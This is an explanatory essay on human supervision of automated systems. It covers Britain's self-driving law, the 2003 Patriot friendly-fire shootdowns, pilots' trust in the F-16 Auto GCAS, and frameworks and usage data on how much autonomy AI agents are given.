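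| Licensed operator | A company running journeys without a user-in-charge | Oversees the journeys and deals with problems such as breakdowns |

While the vehicle is driving itself, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. If it runs a red light, the authorities deal with the authorised entity. The Act requires the vehicle to give the user enough time to take over, and to deal safely with the situation if they do not. J3016 leaves the second requirement optional at level 3. If the user ignores a proper request to take over, they lose their immunity when the time runs out, which gives them a reason to stay awake.

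The Act also lets the government reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, and makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can safely drive itself without monitoring. In June 2025 the government consulted on which terms to reserve, including "self-driving" and "driverless". The offence of confusing drivers could apply even if a company invents a name that is not on the list.

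Most of this depends on further regulations. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward to spring 2026 its permit scheme for small commercial pilots of taxi and bus-like services with nobody at the wheel. On that timetable, carmakers cannot get a private car authorised as self-driving until 2027. Until then, anyone who switches on a driver assistance system in Britain is still legally the car's driver.

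## Over-reliance in the Patriot missile system, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew, although people were supervising the system both times. A Patriot crew has to judge the system mainly by what its own radar and software show on a screen, whereas a driver supervising Autopilot can check it by looking through the windscreen.

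Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. In Iraq its main task was to stop ballistic missiles. The rules also let crews defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and succeeded at least eight times. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

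### Two operating modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot helps classify each track (an object its radar is following) but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The two modes are roughly levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An operator can also abort a missile in flight, as Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in more crowded airspace, where tracks are much easier to misclassify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage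 each step of an interception.

### The Tornado

The first aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado, was returning to a base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in London). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

The pilot had just begun his descent, and the aircraft's flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged it with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

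The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. US Central Command blamed the misidentification on this fault and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The British board treated the fault as one of several contributing factors. It thought the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but the training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

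The battery also had poor links to other units because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board used "autonomous" to describe this isolation, regardless of how much the machine did by itself. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado.

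The crew checked the software's classification with their own IFF challenge, which went unanswered. They learned little from this, because the software already counted a missing reply as evidence that a track was a missile.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, the batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

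On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone more confident that it was a missile. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which shot down the jet and killed White.

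Hawley describes the order differently. The tactical director at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. The director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a news report, quotes Central Command as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for doing so. If the quotation is accurate, it fits Hawley's version better than an account of a direct order to fire.

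The accounts also disagree about what was on the radar. Central Command said operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley blames a false track caused by radar interference, and believes the interceptor's seeker found the jet when there was no missile to find. The Defense Science Board warns that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

In either case, the second battery's report was weaker confirmation than it seemed. Suppose each battery has a 1% chance of mistaking a particular aircraft for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. But if any flight path or interference that fools one also fools the other, both will be wrong once in 100 cases, and the second report adds nothing. Central Command did not explain why the operators were fooled, so nobody can say how strongly the errors were linked.

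None of these accounts includes how long the command centre had to decide. White's father said the missiles hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch, which would have left the director very little time to abort them. An Army board still recommended a reprimand for not aborting them, according to Hawley, who calls this hindsight bias. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

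### Formal and effective supervision

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air defence crews, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate because he was worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley, his colleague Anna Mares and others spent the summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. They concluded that the main human failing was a loss of effective control, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

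Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) write in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that effective control requires supervision to be "actual and not theoretical or abstract" and a decision to fire to come from conscious judgement. By this standard, an operator who approves whatever the system recommends is supervising it only formally. US rules had required "positive human control" of such systems for years without defining it clearly. Hawley says that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

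Hawley holds the Army more responsible than the crews. Patriot reportedly had close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, and later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of error. Even so, the Army reduced the crews' training and used less experienced people. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the Army's abuse of automation led to misuse by its operators.

Hawley and colleagues report that the Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and wrote that crews were "trained to such a limited standard". But the British board found that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado were fully trained. Both can be right, because the crew could have met every requirement of a course that taught them too little about false alarms.

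Hawley had argued against the automatic mode for years and believes that a paper he wrote in 1992 predicted the failures, so he is not a neutral witness. But the Defense Science Board also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. Its task force finished work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team first reported, so it probably reached this view independently. The British board's findings on training also support Hawley's account. Together, these findings are good evidence that the training encouraged over-reliance, though none of the published findings measures how often crews accepted a wrong classification.

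Two of the 11 Patriot engagements (18%) were friendly fire, according to *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment* (Hawley, 2008). That is about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties. The Defense Science Board points out that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could cause a death.

An operator looking at a supposed missile needs to know how often such tracks turn out to be friendly, which the rate per sortie does not show. If nine of the 11 engagements were against real ballistic missiles, the Tornado was the only "anti-radiation missile" that Patriots fired on in the war. A crew that knew real ones were rare would have had more reason to wait, though waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

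### What a level shows, and what the three requirements add

The British summary doesn't specify which mode the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was using. The crew would have approved the launch in semi-automatic mode, or allowed it to proceed in automatic mode. In either mode they would have seen the same symbol, received no identification reply from the aircraft and had the same minute to decide, so knowing the level of autonomy would explain little.

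The level mattered much more in the F/A-18 case, if Hawley is right. In semi-automatic mode, readying the launchers would not have fired anything without further authorisation. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe the switch to automatic mode as trading control, because the operator hands the engagement to the computer. The tactical director needed to know that this had happened. Displaying the level on a screen can therefore be a useful warning, even when the level is little guide to whether supervision works.

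The Air Force's three requirements date from 2019, so none of the inquiries used them. Some of their findings still bear on each requirement.

| Question | Answer for Patriot in 2003 | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Was it proficient in that airspace? | Against ballistic missiles, yes; at telling friendly aircraft from missiles, not well enough | Official findings by the Defense Science Board and the Ministry of Defence |
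| Could crews tell when a classification was doubtful? | Seldom, given their training and poor links to other units | The official findings support the causes; Hawley draws the wider conclusion about supervision |
| Could people and the machine change roles in time? | Automatic mode gave people few points at which to step in | Mainly Hawley's interpretation |

The second question is the most useful for explaining both shootdowns, because more authority to stop the system would not have helped people who saw no reason to use it. A warning that the track only loosely matched an Iraqi weapon might have helped the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado more than an additional control would have. The inquiries did not test such a warning, and it might have distracted crews during a real attack.

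Flexibility is harder to assess. The standby arrangement was meant to give people a larger role, but it made the decision to fire look like a routine order to prepare. A "Fire now?" prompt when someone made a launcher ready would have made the change of role clear, but a crew facing many missiles at once might not have time to answer it. Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high degree of automation, and warns that operators who trust it too little can also cause failures.

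*Meaning-less Human Control* draws lessons for the debate on autonomous weapons from the Patriot cases and three airliner shootdowns, from 1988, 2014 and 2020. The comparison may be useful, but it goes beyond what the 2003 inquiries were meant to establish.

### What changed, and whether it worked

After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units needed specific permission for each engagement, and getting it could take longer than a ballistic missile's flight allowed. Patriots did not fire again during the campaign, and Hawley calls it luck that no more ballistic missiles came. The restriction prevented friendly fire largely by keeping the units from defending against attack. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in force.

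The British board's recommendations focused on identification and coordination. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits should warn of every type of IFF failure. These measures would help Patriot crews only indirectly, by removing a cause of the error before it reached their screens.

The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. It also asked for training exercises with "unbriefed surprises", according to passages that Hawley and colleagues quote from its classified report. The Army added oversight of decisions to fire, taught trainees to question the system's classifications, and included incidents like those of 2003 in their exercises.

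Hawley thought these changes were incomplete because the Army had not made training substantially longer and still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. He and his colleagues cite an estimate that a novice at any complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. Though not specific to Patriot, the estimate suggests that a few extra exercises would not be enough.

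Hawley also reported, without giving figures, that crews testing new software still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. A better test would show crews a mix of real and false missile tracks without warning, and count how many false ones they fired on and how many real ones they let through. The second count is needed because a crew that never fired would never shoot down a friendly aircraft.

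In a more recent friendly-fire case, in December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. Both crew members of the jet that was hit ejected safely, according to a Central Command statement quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy's investigation concluded that the incident was entirely avoidable. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that rushed training and failed equipment contributed, and that the captain had "low situational awareness".

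The Navy had already studied this problem for more than ten years after the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Hawley and colleagues, it concluded that crews needed to practise adapting to ambiguous situations and working as a team. The *Gettysburg* findings support the lesson about training and awareness. They are weaker evidence about over-reliance, because a confused crew can shoot down a friendly aircraft without trusting the machine too much.

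## Automatic ground collision avoidance: designing against disuse

Patriot crews relied too much on a system that was sometimes wrong, whereas engineers working on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for the F-16 fighter worried that pilots would switch it off. Auto GCAS takes control of a jet that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back to the pilot. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in late 2014 and on F-35s in 2019.

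The system is meant to prevent crashes in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft. The pilot may be disoriented, busy with another task, or unconscious because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain. *Auto GCAS*, a page by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, cites Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

### How the system takes over

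Auto GCAS locates the jet on a stored digital map of the terrain, projects its path, and compares that path with the profile of the ground ahead (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*). If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control once the danger has passed. The pilot can override the manoeuvre or switch the system off.

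Two arrowheads called chevrons move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display as the danger grows. They meet when the recovery begins, about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

A May 2016 incident shows why a warning alone is not enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him about his altitude, and his instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

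### Why pilots switch warnings off

Air forces had ground collision warnings long before Auto GCAS. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the warnings or turned the systems off, and they blamed this on the number of nuisance warnings. Niedober and colleagues credit terrain warnings with significantly reducing ground collisions overall. But a study for the Pentagon in 2005 and 2006 found that the collision rate had not changed despite numerous added warning systems. Disuse was probably only part of the reason, since a warning also fails if the pilot is unconscious or reacts wrongly.

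Real threats are rare, so Parasuraman and Riley's point about base rates applies here. Suppose 1 situation in 10,000 is a real threat, and a warning catches 99% of threats but also sounds in 1% of safe situations. The table shows the results over a million situations, both at that false-alarm rate and at one a hundred times lower.

| | False alarms in 1% of safe situations | False alarms in 0.01% of safe situations |
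|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 100 | 100 |
| Threats that set off a warning | 99 | 99 |
| Safe situations that set off a warning | 9,999 | 100 |
| All warnings | 10,098 | 199 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 1% | 50% |

With the first system, a pilot hears about 101 false warnings for every true one. Even if the system caught every threat, still only 100 of its 10,099 warnings, or 1%, would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold would make about half the warnings true. For nine in ten to be true, the rate would have to fall about ninefold again, to roughly one false alarm in 90,000 safe situations.

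A warning can be a nuisance even when the danger is real. Fighter pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose, and a pilot who is about to pull up doesn't need a warning. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues therefore count a recovery as a nuisance activation if it starts before the pilot considers it necessary. By that definition, a system could predict every collision correctly and still annoy pilots. An unwanted recovery is also worse than an unwanted warning, because it moves the aircraft.

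### Avoiding collisions comes third

The designers ranked their priorities in an order that seems odd for a safety system, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission, which means no nuisance activations.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

According to the FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction*, the system does nothing unless it can confirm that the danger is real and that intervening would make things safer. This means accepting some crashes that a system quicker to intervene might have prevented.

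The ranking makes sense if nuisance activations lead to disuse. Suppose one version of the system prevents 99 of 100 potential crashes when it is on, but pilots find it so annoying that they leave it off half the time. Another version is more cautious about intervening and prevents only 90, but pilots always leave it on. If potential crashes are equally likely whether the system is on or off, the first version prevents about 50 of the 100 and the second prevents 90.

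In 1997, the US Air Force ran flight tests with Sweden, which had joined the programme, to find out what pilots would consider a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

Pilots accepted a recovery if it was aggressive, using much of the jet's ability to manoeuvre, and started neither too early nor too late. The earliest acceptable start was about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid the ground. Engineers called this margin the nuisance budget, and it had to cover all of the system's errors. The map, the sensors and the predicted pull-up are all slightly inaccurate, so the system has to start the recovery a little early to be safe.

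Earlier work had measured nuisance by height above the ground, which is a poor guide. If a jet flying at 485 knots over flat terrain holds its speed and pulls 5 g at once, it loses about 80 feet while pulling out of a 10-degree dive and about 2,500 feet while pulling out of a 60-degree dive. A system that intervened at a fixed height of 1,000 feet would act more than six seconds before it had to in the shallow dive and far too late in the steep one. A system that intervened 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would act at about 290 feet in the shallow dive and 3,500 feet in the steep one.

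*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS acts only after a human pilot would have acted, so an alert pilot should rarely notice it. By then, the reason the pilot hasn't acted no longer matters, so the system doesn't have to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or bold.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither count has a date, so the manufacturer may have updated its figure more recently.

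Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. This is easy to accept for the unconscious student, but less certain for a distracted pilot who might have looked up a second later. The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. That figure seems to come from the design goal, which Lyons and colleagues describe as preventing up to 98% of historical incidents, rather than from a success rate measured in service.

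The test record is more direct evidence that the recovery works. Air Combat Command reports that 103 evaluation flights, completed in 2010, included 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. A system that fails once in 560 attempts on average would still have about a 5% chance of no failures in 1,670 independent trials. Test pilots also knew what the system was about to do, so the flights were not evidence of how ordinary squadrons would react to it.

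Other air forces now want the system. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Taiwan asked for it after a fatal crash in 2018 but is still waiting, partly because its older F-16s have analogue flight controls. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before waking up after repeated calls from another pilot. A month later, another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea.

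NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) reports that Taiwan hopes to finish installing Auto GCAS by the end of 2027. It also quotes former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te, who warned against blaming the January crash on the missing system. Auto GCAS depends on data from the jet's mission computer and could not have worked if that computer had failed.

### What the test pilots thought

Pilots put up "fierce resistance" to the system during its development, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from a society of air safety investigators. Some people in the Air Force told Koltai and colleagues that good pilots don't fly into the ground and so would not need it. Rumours added to the resistance. Some pilots had heard that Auto GCAS did not work, although none of the jets that had crashed carried it, and others wrongly believed they had flown with it.

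Before the system entered service, Koltai, Ho, Lyons and others surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown it. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, the chevrons, and a recovery that resembled what they would have done themselves. A good opinion of the engineers raised their trust even before they flew with the system.

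Eleven of the pilots plotted their trust in the system against its capability, both for when they first encountered it and for later. Most began with too little trust and ended just below the line where trust matched capability. The pilots attributed this caution to their training. They estimated the system's capability themselves, so if they misjudged it, their trust could seem well calibrated when it wasn't.

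There were also signs of misuse. Three of the 15 said the system would change the way pilots flew, and one admitted feeling more comfortable flying lower. Pilots disagreed about the chevrons because the symbols let a pilot recover before the system does but also show how much closer to the ground the pilot can go. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment that would give the chevrons to only some pilots and compare how low the two groups flew.

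They acknowledge that people who helped develop the system may have been biased in its favour, and that interviews can't establish what caused the pilots' trust. Fifteen people are also too few to represent fighter pilots in general.

### Three years in the squadrons

Researchers then followed operational pilots from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results for the F-16.

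| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, many pilots knew little about the system, and early errors added to the uncertainty. Some units flew with it switched off, and some pilots turned it off for formation flights. Turning it off in close formation is not necessarily disuse, since a sudden pull-up next to another jet could be dangerous. An early save, the test pilots' good reputation, and explanations of what had caused the errors all increased trust.

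Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that pilots in the first-year interviews generally trusted the system appropriately. This account is more favourable than Lyons's summary but compatible with it, because moderate trust may be the right amount for a new system with faults. Ho and colleagues also found that pilots often attributed those faults to hardware problems, and that activations did not harm the system's reputation.

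Lyons describes the 2016 student save, and especially its video, as the tipping point. The Air Force released the video that September. By the third year it was "kind of legendary", and another save, of a student and an instructor, had removed most of the remaining doubt. Pilots had also begun triggering the recovery themselves for practice, so they knew what it felt like before they needed it.

The video probably helped, but the study can't separate its effect from other changes. Training improved, more pilots experienced an activation, and engineers used the researchers' findings to improve the system. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half. If pilots who doubted the system were more likely to drop out, average trust would have risen even if nobody changed their mind.

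The ratings are also self-reports, and a pilot who praises the system in an interview may still switch it off in the air. Flight records of how often pilots left it on would measure disuse better. To test the video's effect, researchers could have shown it to some squadrons a few months before the others and compared the two groups' flight records.

Very high trust can also be a problem. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at targets on the ground). This may have helped them pull up in time, but it resembles the use that had worried some of the test pilots. To tell whether it was helpful or worrying, researchers would need to know whether pilots were flying lower than before.

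### Level, proficiency or evidence

Auto GCAS is hard to place on a scale of autonomy. Koltai and colleagues asked the test pilots which of Sheridan and Verplank's levels was the highest they would accept for it, and 64% chose level 7, where the machine acts and then reports. In practice, the system is closer to level 6, which allows a short time for a veto, when the pilot is conscious and can see the chevrons and override the recovery, but an unconscious pilot cannot veto it. During the rest of the flight, the pilot flies the aircraft.

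A high level of autonomy therefore describes only a few seconds of a very narrow task. The Air Force's flexibility test doesn't add much, since the only flexibility it identifies in the system is a change of role. A squadron commander in 2015 couldn't have predicted from either description whether pilots would leave the system on.

The level stayed the same while trust rose from moderate to very high, so it can't explain the rise. It may explain some of the early resistance, since pilots dislike losing control of their aircraft. But the test pilots with the least experience of Auto GCAS accepted the lowest levels, which suggests that experience made pilots more willing to give up control. Engineers seem to have understood the pilots' preference. When Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers the same question, 80% also chose level 7.

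Proficiency is a better explanation, but it isn't sufficient. By 2010 the system had a perfect record in 1,670 test recoveries, but five years later operational pilots still trusted it only moderately. Most of them had not seen the tests. The main change was in the evidence they could check for themselves, such as a colleague's account, a video of a jet pulling out of a dive, or a recovery they had triggered in training. That evidence would have turned them against a system that kept interrupting their flights, so it could build trust only because the system was already proficient.

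The narrow task made the evidence easier to provide. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can generally verify a safety mechanism more easily than a controller that also has to perform well, because they don't have to consider all of the controller's other goals. Pilots can also judge a system that does one thing from a short video, but they would learn little that way about a drone that can change its task, role and methods.

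A pilot deciding whether to leave the system on needs to know both that it can prevent a crash and how often it takes over without good reason. A video of a save shows only the first. When the FAA, the US aviation regulator, evaluated a similar system for light aircraft, it examined protection and nuisance separately.

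## AI agents: levels and profiles in 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. If asked to fix a bug, it can search files, edit code, run commands and check the results before it replies. An agent may take hundreds of different actions in an afternoon, whereas Auto GCAS takes control for a few seconds in one kind of emergency. An agent's user can approve too much, as the Patriot crews did, or switch off the safeguards because they interrupt too often, as pilots did with ground warnings.

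In 2025, researchers proposed two ways of describing agents: a new set of levels and a profile with four dimensions.

### Five levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user. It names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the agent needs | Example from June 2025 |
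|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks for help | Acts only on request or after approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Handovers in both directions and a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences | A way to collect detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
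| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and removes obstacles | Requests for approval, on conditions the user can set | Devin |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only stop the agent | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

They illustrate the levels with a single agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same. A user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. At level 1, the user chooses what to read, and the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis. At level 3, the agent plans the research and asks which areas to explore further. At level 4, it interrupts only to ask for things like a password or the format of the final report. At level 5, it simply delivers the report.

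The example supports Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A developer can make a strong agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on an easy job. They also separate autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and act on it and depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency.

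### Which of the old objections still apply

The Defense Science Board complained that levels drew attention to the computer and away from its work with the operator. Feng and colleagues largely avoid this by starting from the user. They also state which control each level requires, so their table gives developers more guidance than Sheridan and Verplank's.

Giving a whole agent one level is still a problem. A coding agent might read files freely, ask before deleting any, and let the user rewrite its plan, which combines features of levels 5, 4 and 2. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. A maximum of level 4 would be accurate for this agent, but it wouldn't show which actions need approval.

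The levels also describe what users are supposed to do. Newman argued that a machine becomes autonomous when nobody is really watching it, and by that reasoning a level 4 agent whose user approves everything unread is effectively at level 5. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among their open questions. The published version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* adds that a safety framework might treat an agent that earns money on its own as more dangerous than one that needs approval, although the risks are similar if approval takes one click.

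Their method for measuring a level weakens their separation of autonomy from capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, it repeats the tasks with a tester's approvals, then with advice, and so on. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to pass.

Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks alone, 80% with approvals and 90% with advice. With the same design, it would be at level 5 if the threshold were 65%, level 4 if it were 75% and level 3 if it were 85%. A better model in the same software might complete 90% alone and reach level 5 under all three thresholds. The test therefore partly measures what Johnson and colleagues call self-sufficiency, whereas the levels are defined by how much freedom the designers give the agent. A certifier could avoid this confusion by checking when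 the agent stops and what its user can control, whether or not it completes the task.

An independent body would issue the certificates. In the published essay, Feng and colleagues suggest government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or private companies. Independent certification improves on the driving levels, which manufacturers assign to their own cars. But a new tool or environment can invalidate a certificate, and developers change their agents often. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster renewal for minor changes, though someone would have to decide which changes count as minor.

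### A profile with four dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores each agent from 0 to 5 on four properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the ability to affect the environment. Goal complexity is the ability to break a goal into smaller ones and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks the agent can do.

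| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each score suggests a different precaution. A highly autonomous agent may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. An agent with high efficacy needs stricter safety measures because it can do more damage, and the work of an agent with complex goals is harder to check. A very general agent may need rules that apply across industries. A regulator who saw only the average of the four scores wouldn't know which precaution to require.

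The profile gives only a partial ordering, as ALFUS did. Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT and AlphaGo on all four dimensions, and Waymo's car scores higher than AlphaGo on all four. The other three pairs can't be ranked without weighting the dimensions.

The efficacy score also has hidden weights. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take the score from a table that combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, reached through people, or physical. In effect, the table adds 1 to 3 points for the agent's impact to 0 to 2 points for the environment. An agent with complete control of a simulation therefore scores 3, the same as one that can make only minor changes in the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that particular uses may need different weights.

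The table also leaves room for disagreement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 1 for efficacy because the rules of Go limit what it can change, but another rater might give it a 3 because it has mastered the game's simulated world.

Their autonomy scale shares a drawback with the driving levels it adapts. An agent with a score of 4 can work independently "in certain circumstances", but the score doesn't specify which ones. More importantly, none of the four dimensions measures how often the agent is right, or whether its user can tell when it is wrong. A new version that made half as many mistakes could therefore have the same profile.

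*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) draws a list of attributes from 21 scholarly works, including the ability to coordinate with other agents, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't score separately. It also quotes an older definition from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which says an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations and learning. A program that repeats a fixed procedure every night with nobody watching would have very little autonomy by that definition, but Feng and colleagues might put it at level 5.

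### How people supervise agents in practice

A level or profile taken from an agent's design doesn't show how much freedom its users give it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied two sets of records for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). One covered whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. The other was a sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude classify them.

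| Measure | First group or period | Second group or period |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which users approve all actions automatically | About 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% for people with about 750 sessions |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% for people with about 10 sessions | About 9% for more experienced people |
| Length of the longest one in 1,000 turns | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes in January 2026 |
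| Actions with some human involvement, in other companies' agents | 87% on the simplest tasks | 67% on complex tasks |

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. The median turn took about 45 seconds, so unattended work grew only in a tiny share of turns. The longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic suggests that users' trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed to this growth.

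Experienced users used automatic approval more and also interrupted more often. Anthropic sees this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting are only weak evidence of safety. In 32% of the interruptions that Claude classified, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were following the task, but they might still have overlooked a dangerous command.

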